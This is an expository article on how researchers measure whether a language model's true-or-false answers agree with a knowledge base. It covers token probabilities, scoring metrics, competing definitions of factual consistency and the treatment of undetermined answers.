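# Measuring whether a language model's true-or-false answers agree with a knowledge base

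## Knowledge bases, yes-or-no questions and next-word probabilities

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. It also picks up many facts this way, and one of the simplest ways to measure how many is to ask it questions whose answers are in a knowledge base, a stored collection of facts. For example, a researcher asks the model "Is an albatross a bird?", converts its reply into a truth value ("yes" becomes true, "no" becomes false), and looks up the statement "an albatross is a bird" in the knowledge base, which lists it as true. The model agrees with the knowledge base on this fact if it answered "yes" and disagrees if it answered "no". Researchers compute a score from a few thousand such questions.

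In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) use the albatross example to introduce the term "factually consistent", which describes a model whose answer about a fact matches the truth value in the knowledge base. Their wider aim was to train models that contradict themselves less often. Separate experiments address whether agreement with a knowledge base helps with that.

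### Facts as triples

Most large knowledge bases store information as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. The object can be a person, a thing or a plain value such as a date. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) splits a sentence about Leonard Nimoy, the actor who played Spock in Star Trek, into five triples, including (LeonardNimoy, profession, Actor), (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (StarTrek, genre, ScienceFiction). Triples can be drawn as a graph, with people and things as dots and relations as arrows between them, which is why many authors use "knowledge graph" to mean much the same thing as "knowledge base". The albatross fact also fits the pattern, although Calanzone and colleagues write it as a pair, (albatross-is, bird), with the relation combined with the subject.

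Volunteers write some knowledge bases, such as Wikidata, the sister project of Wikipedia. Software builds others by extracting triples from Wikipedia's information boxes or from ordinary web text. Both methods produce some errors. Nickel and colleagues cite estimates, from manual checks and from the projects themselves, of about 99% accuracy for Freebase, a large public knowledge base of the time, and over 95% for another, YAGO2. So when a model and a knowledge base disagree, the model is usually wrong, but sometimes the knowledge base is.

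### What a missing fact means

Gaps in a knowledge base are a bigger problem than errors. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) follows the standard definition of a knowledge base as a finite set of positive statements. Such a set lists what is true but not what is false. A statement missing from it is taken to be false under the closed-world assumption, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown.

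Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small knowledge base about Marie Curie that lists only Poland as her country of citizenship. The answer to whether she was a Polish citizen is "yes" under either assumption. For Australia, the closed-world answer is "no", which is correct, and the open-world answer is "unknown". But Curie was also a French citizen, which the example leaves out, and the closed-world answer for France would incorrectly be "no".

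The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, where a person who is not on the list does not work there, but not a general store of world knowledge. Nickel and colleagues report that Freebase lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, even though its rules made that entry mandatory. Under the closed-world assumption, all of these people would wrongly be treated as having no place of birth.

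Razniewski and colleagues point out that the open-world assumption never permits the answer "no". This is a problem for testing a model with true-or-false questions, since the right answer to some of them should be "false". Storing false statements explicitly solves the problem. The collection that Calanzone and colleagues use pairs every statement with a truth value, so "an albatross is a bird" is marked true and "a computer is a bird" is marked false. For statements in the collection, a tester can compare the model's answer with the recorded value, without guessing what a statement's absence means.

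The number of possible false statements is practically unlimited, so whoever builds the test has to choose which ones to include. A test full of statements like "a computer is a bird" is easier than one full of statements like "a bat is a bird." The choice also sets the ratio of false statements to true ones, which has a large effect on some scores.

### Language models as knowledge bases

The idea of querying a language model as if it were a knowledge base goes back to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues' *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), turned each into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing object. The approach was attractive because building a knowledge base from text takes a chain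 of programs, each of which can introduce mistakes, whereas a language model needs no fixed list of relations and no human labelling. BERT-large, the largest model they tested, held relational knowledge comparable to that of a knowledge base that an off-the-shelf extraction program had built from sentences known to contain the facts. It did very poorly on some relations, particularly those where a subject can have several correct objects.

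Seven years after the proposal, a knowledge base built from a language model is available to download. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for triples about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then asked about the people and things in those triples, and so on. After 70 days and $6,992 in fees, they had 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. They report in *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) that human checkers compared a sample of 200 triples with evidence from the web and judged 94.5% true and 2.0% false.

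Their work gives another reason to distrust the closed-world assumption. Of 1,000 entities they sampled, 36.8% were absent from Wikidata. But in a separate sample of 200, the checkers could verify 96% of the entities on the web, so most of those absent from Wikidata must be real.

A model and a knowledge base differ most when neither has the answer. The knowledge base returns an empty result, as Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) point out in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, while a language model can produce a plausible guess. Yes-or-no questions make guessing easier. In Petroni and colleagues' test, the model had to pick "Florence" from about 21,000 words. A binary question (yes or no, true or false) already contains the object, so the model only has to judge whether it is correct. If half of the statements on a list are true, random guessing gets half of the answers right on average.

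### From a question to a single word

A language model does not produce a yes or a no directly. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text it receives it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: the probability that this token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the calculation in two steps. The network first gives each token a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that are all positive and add up to 1. If token $i$ has the score $u_i$, its probability is

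$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The same calculation can answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence as positive or negative by placing it in a prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For the albatross question, we compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" right after the question. The model may also give some probability to other tokens, such as "Albatrosses", which could start a longer reply, or "I", which could start "I am not sure".

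To produce a reply, a program has to pick one token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same output whenever the model, the text and the computed probabilities are the same. Jurafsky and Martin note that people rarely use it for longer texts because the result tends to be generic and repetitive, but this matters little when the whole answer is one word. The usual alternative is sampling, in which the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, greedy decoding always returns "yes", whereas sampling returns "no" in about four runs out of ten.

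A setting called the temperature, written $\tau$, controls how adventurous the sampling is. The program divides every score by $\tau$ before it applies the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and moves probability towards the leading token, while a higher one shrinks the gaps and evens the probabilities out. For the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

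| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The words are in the same order in every row because dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their ranking. Greedy decoding therefore picks "all" at any temperature, and the temperature affects only sampling. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

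### Adding up the answers

The obvious way to score a model over many facts is accuracy, the share of its answers that match the recorded truth values. Accuracy works well when true and false statements are about equally common, but it can be very misleading when they are not. Google's introductory machine learning course gives the example of a useless program that always predicts "negative" and is still 99% accurate, because only 1% of the cases are positive.

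Precision and recall look at the true statements only. Precision is the share of the statements the model called true that really are true. Recall is the share of the true statements that the model called true. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean, for which Hockenmaier, in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, gives the formula, with $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

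In a hypothetical knowledge base of 1,000 statements, 100 are true and 900 are false, a mix close to that of some real test sets. Model A answers "false" to every statement. Model B answers "true" to 90 of the true statements and 90 of the false ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True facts answered "true" | 0 | 90 |
| True facts answered "false" | 100 | 10 |
| False facts answered "true" | 0 | 90 |
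| False facts answered "false" | 900 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0 (by convention) | 0.64 |

The two models have the same accuracy, although Model A has shown no ability to tell a true statement from a false one. Their F1 scores differ. Model A called nothing true, so calculating its precision means dividing by zero, a case that lecture slides from Wellesley College also work through. By convention, its F1 is set to 0.

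The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't get a good score from high recall alone. A third model that answered "true" to everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 score is 0.18.

F1 also does not count the 810 false statements that Model B correctly rejected, and it changes with the class it is computed for. Model A's F1 would be 0.95 if it were computed for the false statements instead of the true ones. A reported F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class it refers to. For factual consistency, that is normally the true statements.

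### Three meanings of "factual consistency"

Researchers use "factual consistency" to mean at least three different things, and a result about one may not hold for the others. Calanzone and colleagues use it to mean agreement with a knowledge base, as in the albatross example.

In work on summarisation, "factual consistency" usually means faithfulness to a source text. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) compares automatic methods for detecting unfaithful text. In one of its examples, a news item reports that the American activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92, but a program's summary gives her age as 87. The summary is judged only against the news item, so it is factually inconsistent. If the news item had given the wrong age, a summary that repeated the mistake would have counted as consistent, even though a knowledge base with the right age would have contradicted it. Honovich and colleagues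 chose this strict rule because they considered truth about the world harder to establish than agreement with a given text.

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) use "factual consistency" to mean that a model gives the same answer however a question is worded. In their example, a model completes one sentence about the death of the painter Anne Redpath with "Edinburgh" and a paraphrase of it with "London". They score a model by comparing its answers in pairs, so if two of three paraphrases produce "Edinburgh" and one produces "London", one pair in three agrees. A model that answered "London" every time would get full marks, because the score doesn't measure correctness. They therefore report accuracy separately, and the two can differ. LLaMA-65B, the largest model they tested, was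 right 75% of the time on one standard wording but answered every paraphrase correctly for only 43% of subjects.

Stability is not always desirable. Zheng and colleagues use "factuality" for correct answers and "consistency" for stable ones. They want a model to be stable when it is right and unstable when it is wrong, because a changing answer gives the user a hint that something is wrong. Among the 26 models they tested, the larger ones tended to be more stable in their wrong answers too. Calanzone and colleagues call stable answering "factual self-consistency" and distinguish it from "factual consistency", which is agreement with a recorded truth value. Both of their terms have these meanings below.

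## How factual consistency is defined

### From a fact to a truth value

Calanzone and colleagues define factual consistency for one fact at a time. They start from a knowledge base in which every statement comes with a truth value:

$$D_F = \{(f_1, z^*_{f_1}), \ldots, (f_n, z^*_{f_n})\}$$

Each $f$ is a statement in words, such as "an albatross is a bird", and $z^*_f$ is its recorded truth value, either true (written $\top$) or false ($\bot$). The same letter without the asterisk, $z_f$, stands for the truth value of the model's answer. To find it and compare the two, a tester goes through these steps:

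1. Turn the fact into a question, "Is an albatross a bird?", and give it to the model.
2. Find the most probable next token, $\hat{x}_t$.
3. Check whether this token is a label word. The label words for true include "yes", "true", "Y" and "T", and those for false include "no", "false", "N" and "F".
4. Set $z_f$ to $\top$ or $\bot$ accordingly, or to "undetermined" if the token belongs to neither group.
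5. Compare $z_f$ with $z^*_f$.

If the two match, the model is factually consistent, "or simply factual", with respect to that fact. Otherwise it is factually inconsistent, either because it gives the wrong truth value or because it gives none. For example, a reply that begins "Albatrosses are large seabirds" gives no truth value because its first token is not a label word, so the model counts as inconsistent even though the sentence is correct. Testers do not always follow this rule, and the choice affects their scores. The definition does not apply to a statement that is missing from the knowledge base, because there is no $z^*_f$ to compare with.

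The definition developed over about a year. In the workshop paper *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) called a model factual if it generates "content that satisfies some knowledge base". They wrote the knowledge base as a list of statements without truth values and had no category for undetermined answers. Calanzone and colleagues added truth values and such a category in their September 2024 preprint, and the published version keeps both additions almost word for word.

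Besides the truth value, the definition includes a probability:

$$p(z_f = \top) = p(x_t = \ell_{\mathsf{true}} \mid q_f)$$

Here $q_f$ is the question about the fact, $x_t$ is the token right after it, and $\ell_{\mathsf{true}}$ is a label word for true. Calanzone and colleagues interpret the result as the probability that the model believes the fact. They need a probability because training adjusts a quantity up or down in small steps, and a label of "consistent" or "inconsistent" is too coarse for that.

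### The most probable token and the total probability

The equation leaves one question open. Several tokens count as label words for true, and Calanzone and colleagues do not state whether to add up their probabilities. This can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the token after "Is an albatross a bird?":

| Next token | Counts as | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | false | 0.34 |
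| Yes | true | 0.30 |
| yes | true | 0.12 |
| True | true | 0.06 |
| All others (no label words) | neither | 0.18 |

The most probable token is "No", so $z_f$ is false and the model is factually inconsistent. But the three label words for true have a total probability of 0.48, against 0.34 for "No". If we use the totals instead, $z_f$ is true and the model is factually consistent. "No" ranks first only because the probability of the affirmative answer is split across three tokens. This happens easily because a model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and each of these with a space in front.

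The most probable token is the reply a user gets with greedy decoding. The totals apply to sampling at a temperature of 1, where about 48 replies in 100 would begin with a yes and 34 with a no. The 2025 definition uses the most probable token, so by that definition the model in the example is inconsistent.

Other researchers use the same kind of probabilities differently. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and of all that mean "no", and discards the rest. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for checking statements about images, also compares the total probability for all spellings of "True" with the total for "False". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*,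 use only the most probable spelling of each answer. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of medical questions, uses a single token for each answer and rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, which rules out undetermined answers.

In training, Calanzone and colleagues use another reading, which sets the probability of "false" to 1 minus the probability of "true". Any probability on tokens such as "Albatrosses" therefore counts towards "false". The table applies each rule to the example. For the last row, we assume that the probability of "true" is the sum of the probabilities of its label words.

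| Rule | True | False | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 0.30 | 0.34 | false |
| Total of the label words | 0.48 | 0.34 | true |
| Total, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | true |
| Strongest label word on each side, rescaled | 0.47 | 0.53 | false |
| Total for true, and 1 minus that total | 0.48 | 0.52 | false |

The five rules can disagree only when no label word has a probability above 0.5. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that for most of the models it tested, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were mostly close to 0 or 1. The choice of rule should therefore matter only for the minority of facts on which a model is least certain. Calanzone and colleagues also reduce the spread by telling the model which two words it may use, such as "true" and "false".

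### Factual, self- and logical consistency

Factual consistency means that one answer agrees with one entry in the knowledge base. For example, a "yes" to "Is an albatross a bird?" agrees with the recorded value "true".

Measuring a model's factual self-consistency requires at least two answers but no knowledge base. A model that answers "no" to both "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Do albatrosses belong to the birds?" is self-consistent on this fact, even though both answers are wrong.

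Logical consistency concerns different statements that constrain each other. Calanzone and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" It answered "true" to both. The first answer is factually consistent, but the two cannot be true together. The rule it broke is negation consistency, which requires

$$z_f \oplus z_{\tilde{f}}$$

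where $\tilde{f}$ is the negation of $f$ and $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true.

Another rule is implication. If an albatross is a bird, then it is an animal. A model violates this rule only if it answers "true" to the first statement and "false" to the second. A model that answers "false" to both therefore passes the test that Calanzone and colleagues call implication self-consistency, which uses only the model's own answers. It fails their implication consistency test, which takes the truth of the first statement from the knowledge base. The knowledge base records "an albatross is a bird" as true, so the model should have answered "true" to "an albatross is an animal".

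One of the paper's examples misapplies these rules. The rule is that if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism. LLaMA-2 70B labelled "an albatross is not a living thing" false and "an albatross is not an organism" true, which Calanzone and colleagues count as a violation. But an implication whose first part is false holds whatever the second part is, so these answers satisfy the rule. The second answer instead contradicts the model's other answer, that an albatross is an organism.

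A model that gets every statement in a collection right cannot contradict itself within that collection, as long as the collection doesn't contradict itself. A model with a less than perfect score may contradict itself. For example, a model that answers "true" to everything gets every true statement right but contradicts itself on every pair of a statement and its negation.

Calanzone and colleagues define factual self-consistency only in a footnote and then set it aside because it is harder to measure, since it "strongly depends on the sampling strategy". In the example with "No" at 0.34, greedy decoding makes the model answer "No" every time, so it is perfectly self-consistent on a repeated question. If we instead sample from the same model at a temperature of 1, two independent replies both mean true or both mean false only about 35% of the time ($0.48^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 0.35$).

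This reason is convincing for repeated questions but less so for reworded ones, because a tester can remove the randomness by using greedy decoding for every wording. The tester would still have to write the paraphrases and check that they mean the same thing. Calanzone and colleagues do still measure one form of self-consistency, which is whether a model's answers fit together under the negation and implication rules.

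Other researchers focus mainly on stability. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as having an internal knowledge base and tests whether this knowledge base, rather than an external one, supports a given response. Nobody can look up what an internal knowledge base contains, so the method estimates the support from how consistent the model's answers are across contexts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) uses "factual consistency" to mean giving the same facts to people from different demographic groups. A model that gives the same wrong answers every time could do well on both measures.

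### Alignment with the world, and entailment

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "factuality consistency" as the degree to which a model's responses align with real-world knowledge. Calanzone and colleagues (2025) instead judge each fact as consistent or not, so a degree appears only in the share of facts that match. They also compare the model's answers with a particular knowledge base rather than with the world. If a knowledge base wrongly listed the albatross as a mammal, a model that denied this would be inconsistent with the knowledge base but aligned with real-world knowledge.

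In practice the second difference is small, because nobody can compare an answer directly with the world. Cheng and colleagues have fact-checking systems compare answers with reliable knowledge sources. They also adopt Calanzone and colleagues' description of factual consistency as agreement with single facts in a knowledge base.

A stricter definition comes from Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They require

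$$\mathcal{KB} \models A$$

which means that the knowledge base $\mathcal{KB}$ entails the answer $A$: in every situation where all the statements in the knowledge base are true, the answer is true as well. They list this as one constraint beside negation, implication and transitivity (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C), and their overall score is 1 only if an answer satisfies all the constraints, and otherwise 0.

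Matching and entailment can give different results when the knowledge base has no entry for a statement. For example, a knowledge base might contain only two entries, "an albatross is a bird" and "every bird is an animal", both true.

| The model asserts | Match with a recorded value | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| An albatross is a bird | consistent | satisfied |
| An albatross is not a bird | inconsistent | not satisfied |
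| An albatross is an animal | no verdict | satisfied |
| An albatross can drink seawater | no verdict | not satisfied |

In the third row, entailment covers more than matching because it can use facts that follow from the entries. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes an example knowledge base on medication safety with 940 statements. People entered 228 of them, and a program inferred the other 712. A test that used only the entered statements would miss about three quarters of the total.

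In the fourth row, entailment is stricter. Albatrosses can drink seawater, but the two entries do not establish whether they can, so a correct answer fails. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false output from language models, similarly classifies unverifiable information that a model presents as fact as a "factual hallucination". Such a strict rule is sensible for an assistant that should repeat only what an approved source supports, but it is a poor measure of what a model knows because large knowledge bases have many gaps.

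Mohsin and colleagues' formula tests for entailment, but they describe their aim more loosely, as answers that do not contradict established sources. The claim about seawater contradicts neither entry, so it would meet the looser requirement but fail the entailment test. The two requirements are equivalent only if the knowledge base settles every question the tester asks.

Entailment, like the open-world assumption, also has trouble with the answer "no". If the knowledge base contains only positive facts, a model that correctly denies that an albatross is a mammal would fail, unless the knowledge base also had a rule that no bird is a mammal. Contradictions are another problem, because in standard logic a contradictory set of statements entails everything, so a single pair of conflicting entries would let every answer pass. Matching has neither problem as long as every test statement has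 exactly one recorded truth value.

### From token probabilities to truth values

Calanzone and colleagues treat the probability of a token as the probability that a statement is true. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* that this step needs a correction when the probabilities are used for measurement. Their framework, ModelLog, gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A computer is not an", rather than a yes-or-no question, and looks at the probabilities of possible next words. For each word, it defines a variable that is true if the word is a valid continuation and false otherwise.

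Many words can be valid at once, but their probabilities have to add up to 1. For example, a small model called SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The first continuation is valid, but its probability looks like a firm "false" because "airplane" shares the probability with all the other things that a computer is not.

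Richardson and colleagues correct for this by adding a term $C$ that is larger when there are more plausible continuations:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + C\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

They take the most probable tokens that together make up, for example, 95% of the probability, and set $C$ to the entropy of that group, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. In the two sentences, $C$ is 3.97 and 4.11, which corresponds to 53 and 61 equally likely continuations. They report corrected values of 0.58 and 0.001, but the formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002 for their printed probabilities, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The valid continuation still scores far higher.

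The correction matters less for yes-or-no questions, because few tokens are likely answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.97, it is the only token in the group, so the entropy is 0 and the correction changes nothing. But a milder form of the problem remains. In the example where "No" has a probability of 0.34, the probability of affirming the fact is split among "Yes", "yes" and "True". A simple fix is to add up the probabilities of each answer's label words.

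Richardson and colleagues also compare each score with chance. An implication is true in three of the four possible combinations of truth values, so random answers satisfy it 75% of the time. For a rule $F$, they take the probability $P(F)$ that the model satisfies it and the probability $P_0(F)$ that coin flips would, and compute

$$\rho = \frac{P(F) - P_0(F)}{1 - P_0(F)}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the model satisfies the rule perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to both "an albatross is a bird" and its negation. The probability that exactly one of them is true is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Chance is 0.5, so $\rho$ is −0.64.

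The evaluation covered 12 openly available models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, none of them trained as a chat assistant. The test sentences were generated from two knowledge bases, Open English WordNet and YAGO. On negation, the models did better than chance on only 16% to 23% of the examples.

These rules concern how statements relate to each other, so a model can obey them while getting the facts wrong. Richardson and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the model had to support all the true statements in each example, which is closer to factual consistency. This changed the ranking of the models a great deal. On transitivity examples (a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal), the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, obeyed the rule best, beating chance on 81.0% of examples. In the factual version it beat chance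 on 40.8%, the second-lowest result, while Qwen3-8B rose from 53.7% to 67.4%, the highest. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because coin flips satisfy the rule seven times out of eight but make all three statements true only once in eight. The change in ranking is still good evidence that logical consistency and agreement with the facts are separate properties.

Larger models often did worse than smaller ones on implications, which shows a limit of the method. One test sentence, which uses the cat flea's scientific name, begins "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of". From the smallest to the largest Gemma-3 model, the corrected probability of "flea" rises from 0.07 to 0.83, while that of "insect" falls from 0.78 to 0.03. Under ModelLog, this counts as the model accepting that the animal is a flea and rejecting that it is an insect. A simpler explanation is that "flea" completes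 the sentence better. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The question "Is Ctenocephalides felis an insect?" avoids the problem because "flea" is not an alternative to "yes". This is a good reason to measure factual consistency with binary questions, even though they make guessing easier.

### Factual consistency and accuracy

Factual consistency could be called accuracy under another name. The share of facts on which a model is factually consistent is its accuracy, with undetermined answers marked as wrong. Calanzone and colleagues describe the task as answering binary questions and report the results as F1 scores. Cheng and colleagues describe the same kind of F1 score as a way to assess accuracy.

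The objection is right about the arithmetic. A factual consistency score of 0.8 contains no more information than the model's accuracy or F1 score would, and readers need to check which of the two it is. The truth values also add little when there is an answer key, because anyone who knows the recorded value and whether the model got it right can work out the model's answer, unless that answer was undetermined.

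Truth values become useful when the knowledge base has no answer to compare against. Suppose it has no entry on whether albatrosses sleep in flight. We cannot mark a model's answer right or wrong. But if the model answers "yes" both to "Do albatrosses sleep in flight?" and to "Is it false that albatrosses sleep in flight?", it has assigned true to a statement and its negation, so one of the answers must be wrong. Accuracy does not measure this inconsistency, because it scores each question separately.

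We can also use a model's probabilities to compute how likely its answers are to satisfy a rule. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.6 to "an albatross is an animal". If we treat the two as independent, the probability that it accepts the first and denies the second is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, so it satisfies the rule that birds are animals with a probability of 0.64. Calanzone and colleagues train their models to raise this probability. The training doesn't require knowing whether either statement is true.

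## Answers that are neither true nor false

Many replies to yes-or-no questions contain neither a yes nor a no. Calanzone and colleagues define a model as factually inconsistent if it gives such a reply, just as if it gives a wrong answer. But "I don't know" is usually less harmful than a falsehood, and some of these replies are unrelated to what the model knows.

### Why an answer can be undetermined

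The table gives five common causes, with a possible reply to "Do albatrosses sleep in flight?" for each.

| Cause | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Unexpected format | "Albatrosses spend years at sea and can rest on the wing." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that question." |
| Admitted ignorance | "I don't know." |
| Vague statement | "It depends on what you mean by sleep." |
| Conflicting evidence | "Some researchers think so, but others disagree." |

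A more flexible parser would pick up the answer in the reply with an unexpected format. A refusal may come from safety training and doesn't show whether the model knows the fact. The last three replies contain information about the model's knowledge or about the question. A tester who checks only the first token can't tell these cases apart, because both a refusal and an admission of ignorance can begin with "I".

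Testers who read the whole reply can sort undetermined answers by kind, but they do not always score the kinds differently. Zheng and colleagues divide what they call uninformative responses into those that repeat the same string, those with no relevant content, such as an empty reply, and those in which the model states that it is unsure or unable to answer. They score all three the same, so a model that repeats a string or returns an empty reply gets as much credit as one that replies "I am not sure".

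Malformed replies are now less of a problem. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen and colleagues told six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to end each reply with one of two fixed phrases, and the models did so in all 14,400 evaluations. Allen and colleagues still keep a separate value for malformed replies because smaller models may follow instructions less reliably.

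### Two rules in one paper

Calanzone and colleagues do not use their "undetermined" category in every experiment. In one, they test Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and count every invalid reply as "false". About 90% of the statements in the data are false, so if they had reported accuracy, a model that produced only gibberish would have scored about 90%.

They report F1 instead, which avoids this problem if it is computed for the true statements. F1 then gives no credit for rejecting false statements, so it is the same whether we label invalid replies "false" or "undetermined". An invalid reply about a true statement is a miss under either label, and an invalid reply about a false statement does not affect the score.

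Whether an invalid reply counts as "false" or as undetermined affects the score for implications. Suppose a model answers "true" to "an albatross is a bird" and gives an invalid reply to "an albatross is an animal". The model has violated the rule that birds are animals if the invalid reply counts as "false", but not if it counts as undetermined. Counting invalid replies as "false", as was done for Macaw, can therefore make a model with many invalid replies look less logically consistent than it is.

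### Four ways to score the same answers

Suppose we test two models on 100 statements. Model A gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and its answers to the other 30 are undetermined. Of those 30 statements, 24 are false and 6 are true.

| Treatment of undetermined answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 70% | 65% |
| Leave them out | 70% | 93% |
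| Subtract wrong answers from right ones | 40 | 60 |
| Read them as "false" | 70% | 89% |

Model A is ahead only if undetermined answers count as failures. Model B's 93% is based only on the 70 facts for which it gave a definite answer (65 out of 70). That score needs to be reported with the coverage, the share of facts that received a definite answer, which is 70%. Without the coverage, readers couldn't tell whether a model had scored 100% by answering only the easiest question.

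Counting undetermined answers as "false" gives Model B 24 extra points for statements it did not classify as true or false. The gain depends entirely on how many of those 30 statements are false. If all of them had been true, Model B would have stayed at 65%, and if all had been false, it would have reached 95%.

The way undetermined answers are scored also determines whether guessing raises a model's score. Suppose Model B flips a coin for each of its 30 undetermined answers. On average, it gets 15 right and 15 wrong, for a total of 80 right and 20 wrong. If undetermined answers count as failures, its score rises from 65% to 80%, and it overtakes Model A by guessing alone. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, its score stays at 60. If we leave undetermined answers out, its score falls from 93% to 80%.

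Subtracting wrong answers from right ones assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. More generally, we can give 1 point for a right answer and take away $k$ points for a wrong one. Model A then scores $70 - 30k$ and Model B scores $65 - 5k$, so Model B is ahead whenever $k$ is greater than 0.2. For most uses, a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good, so Model B is the better choice. No single value of $k$ suits every use, because a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

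### The "unclear" option in Global-Liar

An early experiment, *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), shows how much these choices matter with real models. It tested 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on 600 statements from six world regions. Half were true statements from newspapers, and half were false statements from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. The prompt told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to reply "true", "false" or "unclear". The study ran every prompt five times and took the most common verdict.

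The table covers the 300 statements from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. The counts of right verdicts can be calculated from the other columns. A fifth model, a variant of GPT-3.5 that accepts longer texts, did about as well as the June version of GPT-3.5.

| Model | True statements marked unclear | False statements marked unclear | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
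| GPT-3.5, March | 9 | 57 | 32 | 202 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 15 | 45 | 40 | 200 |
| GPT-4, March | 9 | 19 | 27 | 245 |
| GPT-4, June | 42 | 12 | 22 | 224 |

Mirza and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 got worse between March and June, because they count "unclear" as wrong in their main results. The other three treatments give different pictures:

| Model | Count as failures | Leave out | Right minus wrong, per 100 | Read as "false" |
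|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 67% | 86% | 57 | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 67% | 83% | 53 | 82% |
| GPT-4, March | 82% | 90% | 73 | 88% |
| GPT-4, June | 75% | 91% | 67 | 79% |

The June version of GPT-4 ranks second, first or last depending on how "unclear" answers are scored. It gave fewer wrong verdicts than the March version, but it marked 42 true statements as unclear, many more than the March version did. Counting "unclear" as "false" turns those 42 answers into errors. It also raises the score of the March version of GPT-3.5 from 67% to 86%, because most of the statements that version marked as unclear happened to be false.

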